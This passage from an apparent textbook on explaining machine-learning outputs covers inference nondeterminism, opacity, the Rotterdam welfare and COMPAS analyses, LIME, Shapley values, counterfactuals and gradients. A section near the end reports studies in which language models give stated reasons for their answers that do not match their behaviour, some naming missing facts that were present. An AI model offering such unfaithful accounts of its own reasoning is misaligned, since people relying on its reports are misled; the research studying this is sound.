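The order of the additions varies because the server processes a different number of requests together at different times. This number is called the batch size. Busy servers run larger batches, and for speed the software divides up the additions differently at different sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common theory was that the order varies because a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and they finish unpredictably. Thinking Machines Lab found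 that this was not the cause. When it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two outcomes are almost tied. This is true of the loan applicant who scores exactly 2 under the altered multiplier. If a larger model reached that score by adding thousands of decimals, one order of addition might give 2.0000 and another 1.9999, and the lender would approve the loan in the first case and refuse it in the second. In a language model, a changed token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so the answers can differ more as they get longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of graphics chips or the chip version can also change answers. The effect is stronger in reasoning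 models, which write out many intermediate steps.

Engineers can remove this obstacle if they accept a slower system. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26, a slowdown of about 62 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later version for SGLang, a program that runs language models. The average slowdown was about 34 per cent. This version also lets users set a random seed for each request, so they can repeat an answer produced at a higher temperature. Without such measures, a person who has the code, the parameters and the exact request may still be unable to reproduce the original answer.

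### Three accounts of opacity

Philosophers and social scientists call the difficulty of understanding such systems opacity. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), an influential article, identifies three sources of it: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine learning algorithms together with the scale at which they become useful. The first and last resemble IBM's two causes of black boxes, secrecy and complexity. Illiteracy is now the easiest of the three to remedy, because a person who cannot read code can ask a language model for help. Withheld parameters fall under secrecy in this scheme, and the 16 billion operations fall under scale, but an answer that changes with server traffic has no obvious place.

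In a 2020 account, the philosopher Kathleen Creel separates knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of how it is implemented in code, and knowledge of a particular run on particular hardware. Code access mainly provides the second kind. An engineer at Thinking Machines Lab could understand how a transformer works and read every line of the server's software, but would still need the batch size, a fact about the particular run, to explain why one answer contained "New York City".

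Søgaard asks which features of neural networks make them opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts cannot tell by inspection why it generally gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot tell how its parameters came from its training data. To test a feature, he adds it to a model that people find easy to understand, such as a small decision tree, and considers whether the model becomes opaque.

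| Feature | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculation with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs that do not change in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal values with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches in a particular order | No | Yes |

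The loan model supports Søgaard's view of inference. It works with continuous values, its max operations make it nonlinear, and a lender could have trained it in small batches, but a reader can still follow it because it has few parts. Søgaard goes further and hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits he has not proved that size is the only cause of opacity.

Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque, because thousands of examples may have changed each parameter and the developer may not have recorded their order. Søgaard adds that different examples will influence two networks that start from different random values, even if both see the same data in the same order. Some step-by-step training methods are exceptions because they are guaranteed to reach the same model whatever the order of the examples. Otherwise, explaining how a model acquired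 its parameters requires the development records, which studying the finished model cannot replace.

### Is a full trace already an explanation?

Someone might object that nothing in a neural network is hidden. If a computer can list every operation that led to an output, then that list is a complete and accurate account of the output's causes, and asking for more seems like asking for the world to be simpler than it is.

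The objection is correct for small models. The four steps that produced the loan applicant's score of 1 are the explanation of that score. For large networks, Søgaard agrees that all the computations are explicit and "could, in theory, be printed out", and he argues that this makes networks less opaque than human beings, whose reasoning nobody can print. But he compares the printout to describing a doctor's diagnosis in terms of billions of neurons, which would be an explanation, but not a useful one.

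Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish transparency from explainability. Both make a model less opaque, but only explainability leads to understanding, and that depends on what the audience already knows. They also cite the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, because the structure of a feather makes sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics.

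A trace is also limited because it records what happened for only one input. A refused applicant usually wants to know what made the difference between refusal and approval, which requires a comparison with a case that did not occur. In the loan model, anyone can make this comparison by putting other numbers into the formula. With a large model, someone has to run it again on other inputs or analyse it with a separate method, and the result is a post-hoc explanation.

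So a full trace is excellent evidence for an explanation, and any proposed explanation should be consistent with it. The trace is itself an explanation only when someone can use it to answer their question.

### A fully visible microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines how well researchers can understand a system when they have complete data about it. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It has 3,510 transistors, and they knew every connection between them. While the chip started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, the simulation recorded the state of every transistor and wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They analysed these data with standard methods from neuroscience. Engineers already understand this chip thoroughly,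 so Jonas and Kording could check their results against how it actually works.

One method was to disable each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to a small part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that the game happens to need at some point, but a careless analyst might mistake one for a transistor specific to *Donkey Kong*.

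Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of several transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it. An analysis of which regions influenced which others found some real connections and missed some obvious ones. A method that reduced all the activity to six patterns correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but these explain little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording concluded that none of the methods came close to the understanding of an engineering student, who would describe the chip in terms of registers, adders and a repeated cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

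The study shows that complete data and these particular methods were not enough to explain the chip, even though people understand it well enough to have designed it and to teach it to undergraduates. The researchers point out that they watched the chip only while it was starting the games, and that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains. The same caution applies to neural networks, though networks are harder to explain in one respect, because nobody designed their internal parts and there is no engineer's diagram to check an explanation against.

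### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

Outsiders have rarely had as much access to a working government model as journalists got in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used machine learning to give each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, and it considered the highest-scoring tenth for investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED investigated how the model produced these scores. According to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the newsroom made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code.

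In its account of the method, Lighthouse Reports explains that the city first supplied the training code, the list of input variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. The city later handed over the trained model, including its parameters. It refused to release the training data and sent charts summarising each variable instead, but the file with the charts accidentally contained a large part of the real records used to develop the model, without names.

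The code and documents showed that the model used 315 variables, including 54 based on caseworkers' subjective judgements. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the system turned a caseworker's written comment into a 1 and an empty comment field into a 0. A note that someone "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that they did not. The code also included a test for whether the model flagged certain groups too often. The city told the reporters that it had never run this test but had run similar ones.

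None of this showed why a particular person had a high score. The model has 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions. Every tree gives the person a small value, and the program combines the 500 values and scales them into the score. A single tree is easy to read. In one, the questions are about the person's age when they had their first child, how long they have lived at their address and the results of their appointments, and the tree gives a value of 0.0066.

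The artist Sam Lavigne built a public website that runs the model and displays the path through every tree. His page *rotterdam risk scores* prints the rules behind one score as continuous text, with well over a hundred conditions, each introduced by "Because". They include the number of words a social worker has written, the number of outgoing emails, "Gender is False" and an age between 47.5 and 64.5. The text ends with a score of 0.6661. Lavigne wanted to emphasise the model's complexity, but the page also shows the limits of a trace as an explanation. A reader learns which conditions the person met, but not how much each one added to the score or which would have had to change to lower it.

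To find out what drove the scores, the reporters ran experiments on the model. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and left all the other variables alone. They then scored both copies and compared each person's two scores. They repeated this for the other variables. Where variables depended on each other, such as being a parent and the number of children, they changed them together. They found more than 130 such dependencies by studying the code and the data, so the code helped them design sensible experiments.

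These experiments separated the effect of a trait from the effects of characteristics that usually accompany it. In the real records, parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics of parents. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real records but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so other differences between men and women had partly hidden the effect of gender. When the reporters changed all the variables for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

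The reporters also started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed several traits in sequence until he became "Sara", an invented single mother. A higher rank meant a higher risk, and people ranked above about 27,000 could expect an investigation.

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
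| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Money problems take Sara over the threshold for investigation only because the reporters changed them last, so this does not show that they are the reason for her investigation. How much each change affects the score can also depend on the order, since a tree may test different traits for women and men, and the same trait can raise one person's score and lower another's. The ranks are approximate because the reporters did not have the city's full list of scores and instead generated 30,000 artificial ones from its average and spread. Because the city selected people by rank, a real person's chance of investigation also depended on everyone else's scores, which a trace of that person's own score does not contain.

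The reporters had full access to the model, but they got their main results by changing inputs and observing outputs, which requires only query access. Having the model still helped because they could run it as often as they liked, and the real records gave them realistic people to test. Youth raised scores more than any other trait, probably because the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The records showed how few young people the model had been trained on, which nobody could have discovered from the code.

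The city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters could not check whether groups with high scores had broken the rules more often. Their experiments may also have created unlikely profiles, such as a person over 60 with a young child, for which the model's scores mean little.

Rotterdam also retrained the model every year. The reporters had the version from 2020 and 2021, which shared about 70 per cent of its variables with the version from 2017 and 2018. Someone the city investigated in 2018 received a score from an older version, so the reporters would have needed that version's parameters to explain the score.

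## How is an output explained when the model can only be queried?

The Rotterdam reporters needed only query access for their main experiments. The standard explanation methods for black boxes are fixed procedures for running experiments of this kind. They differ in which inputs they try and how they summarise the outputs, and they also work on grey boxes whose parameters are available. The loan applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 serves again as an example.

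### Local surrogate models

Even a complicated function usually looks almost straight over a short enough distance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to build LIME, which has five steps:

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise. A text becomes a list of words and an image becomes a set of patches.
2. Make many altered copies by removing some of the parts at random.
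3. Query the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, that makes the total of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, where f(z) is the black box's output.

The multipliers in the fitted model are the explanation. A large positive multiplier means that the part pushed the output up.

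For numerical inputs such as income and debt, LIME tests nearby values instead of removing parts of the input. Suppose an outsider keeps the applicant's income at 5 and tries five debts, with σ = 1.

| Debt | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | −9 | 0.02 |

The best-fitting line falls by 4.88 points for each extra unit of debt. This applicant's score actually falls by 5, because an extra unit takes 2 points off the first term of the formula and 3 off the second. Below a debt of 2, the score falls by only 2 points per unit, so the sample at a debt of 1 makes the line slightly less steep. If all five samples had the same weight, the line would fall by 4.4 points per unit.

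Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that sorted messages from internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that for one message the model relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of the collection and would probably have failed on messages from elsewhere, a problem that could not be seen from its test accuracy.

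The method can only find reasons that can be expressed in its description of the input. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone, removing patches will not show this, since every patch has the same tone. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that even the best straight line may fit poorly if the model bends sharply close to the input. A user can check for this by measuring the surrogate's fidelity on the samples.

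### Shapley values

LIME describes how the score changes for inputs close to the applicant's. A refused applicant may instead want to know how much of the score is due to income and how much to debt. Shapley values are a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a reference input.

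To calculate the shares, start from the reference and switch the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, noting how much the score changes at each switch. The change can depend on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take each input's average. As a formula, the share of input i among M inputs is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over all groups of inputs that leave out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

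With two inputs, there are only two orders and four scores. The example starts with a reference applicant who has an income of 4 and a debt of 1.

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (reference) | 1 (reference) | 6 |
| 5 (applicant) | 1 (reference) | 8 |
| 4 (reference) | 3 (applicant) | −1 |
| 5 (applicant) | 3 (applicant) | 1 |

Switching income raises the score by 2 whether it is switched first (from 6 to 8) or second (from −1 to 1), so its share is +2. Switching debt lowers the score by 7 in either order (from 6 to −1 or from 8 to 1), so its share is −7. The shares add up to −5, which is the applicant's score of 1 minus the reference score of 6.

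Now compare the same applicant with someone who has an income of 3 and a debt of 4.

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (reference) | 4 (reference) | −6 |
| 5 (applicant) | 4 (reference) | −4 |
| 3 (reference) | 3 (applicant) | −3 |
| 5 (applicant) | 3 (applicant) | 1 |

Switching income adds 2 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so income gets the average, +3. Switching debt adds 3 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so debt gets +4. The shares add up to 7, the difference between −6 and 1.

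Debt's attribution has gone from −7 to +4, although the model, the applicant and the score are the same. In this model more debt means a lower score, so the applicant's debt of 3 lowers the score compared with the first reference person's debt of 1 and raises it compared with the second's debt of 4. Both attributions are correct, so a letter telling the applicant that "debt lowered your score by 7 points" is incomplete unless it includes the comparison.

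Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs. The theorem applies only once someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent, and the two tables show how much depends on that decision. The theorem therefore does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that Shapley values are the right explanation.

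### Estimating Shapley values with KernelSHAP

The number of scores doubles with each additional input. Two inputs need 4 scores and 20 need about a million. Rotterdam's 315 variables would need a number of scores with 95 digits. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for black boxes, queries a sample of the combinations and estimates the shares by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. A combination with k of the M inputs switched to the applicant's values gets the weight

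(M − 1) / [ C(M, k)·k·(M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. With ten inputs, a combination that switches just one of them counts 70 times as much as one that switches five. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which in practice means that the fitted sum must match the reference score and the applicant's score exactly.

The loan model shows why this works. With the reference of income 3 and debt 4, switching income alone adds 2 points and switching debt alone adds 3. These add up to 5, but the shares must total 7. The two combinations have equal weight, so the best fit splits the missing 2 points equally, which gives income a share of 3 and debt a share of 4, as before.

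When a model has many inputs, the explanation is an estimate that improves with more queries. For decision trees, a program that can read the parameters can calculate exact values instead.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation skips the division of credit and looks for a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They search for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

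λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises outputs far from the target y′, and the second penalises inputs far from the person's actual data x. The procedure gradually raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points because a single search can get stuck. The different results can also give the person a choice.

For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median, and adding up the results. A given change then counts for less if the input varies widely between people. This distance also tends to produce explanations in which only one or two inputs change, which are easier to read.

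The loan applicant needs a score of 2 and could reach it by earning 5,000 more, which raises income to 5.5, or by owing 2,000 less, which lowers debt to 2.8. If the typical gap is 1 for both inputs, the change in debt is smaller (0.2 against 0.5). If it is 2 for income and 0.5 for debt, the change in income is smaller (0.25 against 0.4). The applicant would therefore get different advice depending on the typical gaps, even though the lender's model is the same.

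Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. At first, the search returned impossible values, such as 0.3 for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When they allowed only 0 and 1 for race and kept a simple distance measure, the search returned a grade average of −1.6. The distance based on typical gaps fixed this, and they wrote the results as sentences such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

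In Wachter and colleagues' table, the counterfactuals for both black students included becoming white, while none of the three white students' counterfactuals changed race. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, "a debt of 2.8 would have been enough" does not mean that the lender ignores income.

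Despite the title, the experiments used more than query access. The researchers searched with ADAM, an optimiser that needs gradients, which they could compute because the networks were their own. Someone limited to queries can try many inputs or estimate the gradients by varying an input slightly, but this takes more queries, and the search may miss the smallest change. For some models, an exact method is guaranteed to find it if the parameters are visible.

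### Plots of average effects

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output over a dataset changes with one input. The analyst gives everyone in the dataset the same value of that input, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. The Rotterdam reporters did something similar when they changed everyone's gender.

The average can hide differences between people. Suppose the lender has two applicants, with debts of 3 and 6. Raising their incomes from 4 to 5 adds 2 points to the first applicant's score and nothing to the second's, because the second still owes more than they earn. The plot would show a rise of 1 point, which is wrong for both.

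### How these methods fail

The choice of reference matters most when the person choosing it has an interest in the result. A lender that wants to blame its refusals on debt can compare every refused applicant with someone who owes almost nothing. LIME's width σ and the distance measure in a counterfactual search are similar choices, although their effects are harder to spot. An explanation should state these choices, and a careful analyst will try several options for each.

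Another problem is that the methods query the model about cases that would never occur. Lundberg and Lee handle an absent input by averaging over the values it would plausibly take, given the others, but they assume the inputs are independent to make the calculation practical. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP still makes this assumption by default. Suppose none of the lender's applicants owes more than they earn, and one has an income of 12 and a debt of 9. Comparing this applicant with the reference (income 4, debt 1) requires a score for an income of 4 and a debt of 9. The loan formula gives −21, and this number affects both shares. In a large learned model such a score may mean little, as with the unlikely profiles in the Rotterdam experiments.

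LIME's results can also vary between runs because it draws its samples at random. With equal weights, a run that tries debts of 2, 3 and 4 gives a slope of −5, while one that tries 1, 2 and 3 gives −3.5. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples have low weights. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the sampling is a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Using more samples reduces this variation, and repeating the procedure shows how large it is.

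More samples do not help if they all come from the wrong region. Near the applicant, at incomes around 5, the loan formula simplifies to 2·income − 5·debt + 6, and a good surrogate will recover exactly this. For a second applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 3, the surrogate predicts a score of 41. The real score is −9, because the third term of the formula takes effect above an income of 20. The second applicant could pay off the whole debt and still score only 0, but would be approved with a lower income of 23.6. A counterfactual search starting from the second applicant would uncover this penalty on high incomes immediately, while any number of samples around an income of 5 would miss it. Code access helps here even without the parameters, because someone who sees that the third max expression depends on income knows to try unusually high incomes.

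Finally, some services return only a decision. All the applicants very close to an income of 5 and a debt of 3 get the same refusal, so a surrogate fitted to them would suggest that neither input matters. Counterfactual search works better here because it continues until it finds inputs that change the decision.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. Outsiders could not even query the tool and had only a fixed set of past scores.

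In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters matched scores given before trial to criminal records from the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score.

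The reporters then fitted a surrogate, a regression that predicted whether a person would get a medium or high score. After allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, they found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get such a score.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that this regression misrepresented the formula. Northpointe's guide described the violent crime score as a weighted sum in which age had a fixed multiplier. The researchers plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. If most ages include someone with the lowest possible risk on every other factor, these lowest scores show the effect of age alone. Under the published formula they should lie on a straight line, but they formed a bent one. For the general score, each extra year lowered the score by about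 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 up to 50 and 0.021 after that.

The researchers subtracted this age effect and tried to predict what remained, with and without race. In their most accurate model, including race reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a model that describes age poorly can make race look important, which could explain why ProPublica's regression showed a larger effect.

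This criticism was partly inaccurate. The 2018 version says that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, but the reporters' table divides age into three bands, with cut-offs at 25 and 45. The published version, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), says only that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". The underlying concern still applies, because the bands treat a defendant of 26 like one of 44.

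In the alternative analysis, the researchers lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on drug use. After they subtracted the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained. They accept that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the researchers took this as a sign that they had been right about age. The company also explained that it counted arrests, not charges. When the researchers repeated part of their analysis using arrests, the effect of criminal history became somewhat clearer.

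ProPublica's comparison of error rates does not depend on any of this, because it uses only the scores and what happened afterwards, but it cannot show what is in the formula. Rudin and her co-authors found that a model that used only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Several formulas can fit the same past scores about equally well and still treat race differently. With query access, someone could have settled the argument about the bent line in minutes by changing a defendant's age and leaving every other answer the same.

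### Removing parts of a prompt

People can query language models much more freely, but a prompt has no obvious equivalent of income or debt, so analysts usually treat each sentence or passage as an input and remove it. The simplest version, leave-one-out, deletes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without a passage, that passage gets a share of 0.6.

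Removing passages and checking whether the answer changes is a natural test for a chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents, because it shows which document the answer relied on. However, removing one passage at a time can miss a source if two passages contain the same fact. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither gets credit, even though removing both would change it. Shapley values avoid this by also testing the removal of both passages, and would give each half the credit. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a common compromise, which is to remove various groups of passages and fit a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate normally applies to a single prompt, so each new prompt needs another round of queries. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few queries are enough to estimate all the leave-one-out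 values at once.

A user may not be able to see the model's probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that standard LIME needs them, and classes access to them as a "gray-box" setting. For models that return only text, the paper uses a version of LIME that measures how much the answer deteriorates when sentences are removed. This measure is rougher, since an answer's wording can change without changing its meaning. Language models' answers also vary randomly, so some differences will appear even when no sentences are removed.

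### Asking the model for its reasons

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. This takes little effort and produces fluent explanations, but the explanation is another output of the same model and might have little to do with how it produced the answer. Researchers therefore test whether stated reasons match the model's behaviour. For example, they can ask a model which small change to a text would have altered its answer, make the change and query the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the standard that a faithful counterfactual should change the model's decision.

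Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested a different kind of reason, the one a model gives for rejecting an option. He gave six open models questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. After a model chose, he asked which option it had ruled out and what was missing from that option's profile. He then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the original question again. If the stated reason had influenced the choice, the model should now be more likely to pick the rejected option.

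One question asked which film's director had died later. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters said that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. It kept its original answer when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, or put the sentence about the death in the profile of a film it had not mentioned. (The date was false, but the test required only that the profile no longer lacked one.)

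Across many questions, the results were mixed. For three models choosing between four options, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The difference was not statistically significant when the same models had six options, and three other models showed no clear effect. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option the model had named than when he added it to an option the model had not mentioned. The models may therefore have correctly identified a close alternative but not why they rejected it.

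About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. A reader can catch such errors by checking the profile, without querying the model again.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a broader test. The researchers asked other models to predict how a model would answer related questions, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that stated reasons contain information about a model's behaviour, though even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

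The two studies are compatible because an explanation can help someone predict a model's general behaviour even if the specific fact it names did not decide a particular case. The models in Rastogi's study are small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones might do better. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that faithfulness stops improving reliably with size once models pass a modest level of ability, so size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Earlier, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that such explanations "cannot generally be trusted".

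Stated reasons can also change when a user repeats the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that one run is not enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful. For a practical decision, it is safer to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing the part of the input it refers to and checking whether the output changes.

### Are approximate explanations worth having?

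The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who led the COMPAS reanalysis, argued in 2019 that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. She wrote that an explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, and "one would not need the original model in the first place". She recommends starting with a model that people can understand. She and her colleagues cite several studies in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as black boxes.

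Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, restates the objection for language models and makes three complaints. Explanations are unstable, since small changes to an input can lead to very different explanations of the same output. People cannot use them to contest a decision, because they would be challenging only an approximation of the model. And a list of influential inputs does not show whether the decision was defensible. But he thinks Rudin's remedy is no longer available in many fields, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He proposes using a Bayesian network written by experts for the reasoning and a language model to read the documents and write up the result. He admits that translating between the two is an unsolved problem.

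*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that post hoc explanations are approximate but argues that they can still be useful. Doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet patients and colleagues rely on them. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw saliency maps with the AI's predictions. The radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

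The same article reports that people can trust explanations with no real content as much as genuine ones, and that in some studies explanations made people rely on the AI too much or made their joint decisions with it worse. The lung experiment gives only limited support to query-based methods, because saliency maps normally need the model's gradients as well as its outputs. Hatherley and colleagues suggest precautions, such as showing several explanations or asking doctors to make their own judgement first.

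Rudin's argument is stronger against surrogates that claim to describe a whole model than against answers to narrow questions. "With a debt of 2.8 the lender would have approved the loan" is exactly true of the loan model, yet much shorter than the formula. The Shapley shares of +2 and −7 are also exact if the explanation names the reference. Instability is not always a defect of the explanation either. The effect of debt in the loan model jumps from −2 to −5 points per unit at a debt of 2, so two almost identical applicants on either side of that value should get different explanations.

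A counterfactual also partly addresses Leonelli's complaint about contesting decisions, because anyone with query access can enter the changed figures and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the applicant has proof that the explanation was false. His complaint about defensible decisions is harder to address, because queries cannot show whether a lender should refuse someone with a debt of 3.

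## How do gradients and activations help to explain an output?

An analyst who can only query a model learns how its score responds to debt by changing the debt and comparing the scores. An analyst who also has the parameters can calculate this response exactly, as a gradient, and read the activations, which are the values the model computes between the input and the score.

Obtaining gradients or activations requires access to the model's parameters, or an interface through which the developer returns internal values while keeping the parameters private. Code access alone is not enough. For example, nobody can calculate the gradient of a term such as a·max(0, x1 − x2) without the learned multiplier a. According to Seldon's manual, the gradient-based methods in the Alibi library need the neural network itself, loaded in a programming framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch.

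### Plain gradients

The gradient for input i, written ∂f/∂x_i, is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes slightly. For the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, the first two max expressions are positive and the third is 0. Close to this applicant, the loan formula is therefore

s = 2·(x1 − x2) − 3·(x2 − 2)

The gradient is +2 for income and −5 for debt, so another 1,000 of debt would lower the applicant's score by half a point. LIME needed five queries to estimate the slope for debt, and its estimate was −4.88.

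For a neural network, software calculates gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, multiplying the rates of change along each path to an input and adding the products. In the loan model, debt affects the score at a rate of −1 × 2 through the first term and 1 × −3 through the second, for a total of −5. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the inputs. An analyst with only query access would need at least one extra query per input to estimate them, or 10,000 for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels.

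A gradient describes the effect of small changes and does not divide the score among the inputs. An obvious way to turn it into an attribution is to multiply each input's gradient by the input's difference from its reference value. Compared with the reference applicant, who has an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the applicant's income is 1 higher and debt is 2 higher, which gives shares of +2 and −10. These add up to −8, but the score falls by only 5, from 6 to 1. The share for debt is wrong because the calculation subtracts 5 points per unit over the whole distance, while each extra unit between a debt of 1 and a debt of 2 lowers the score by only 2 points.

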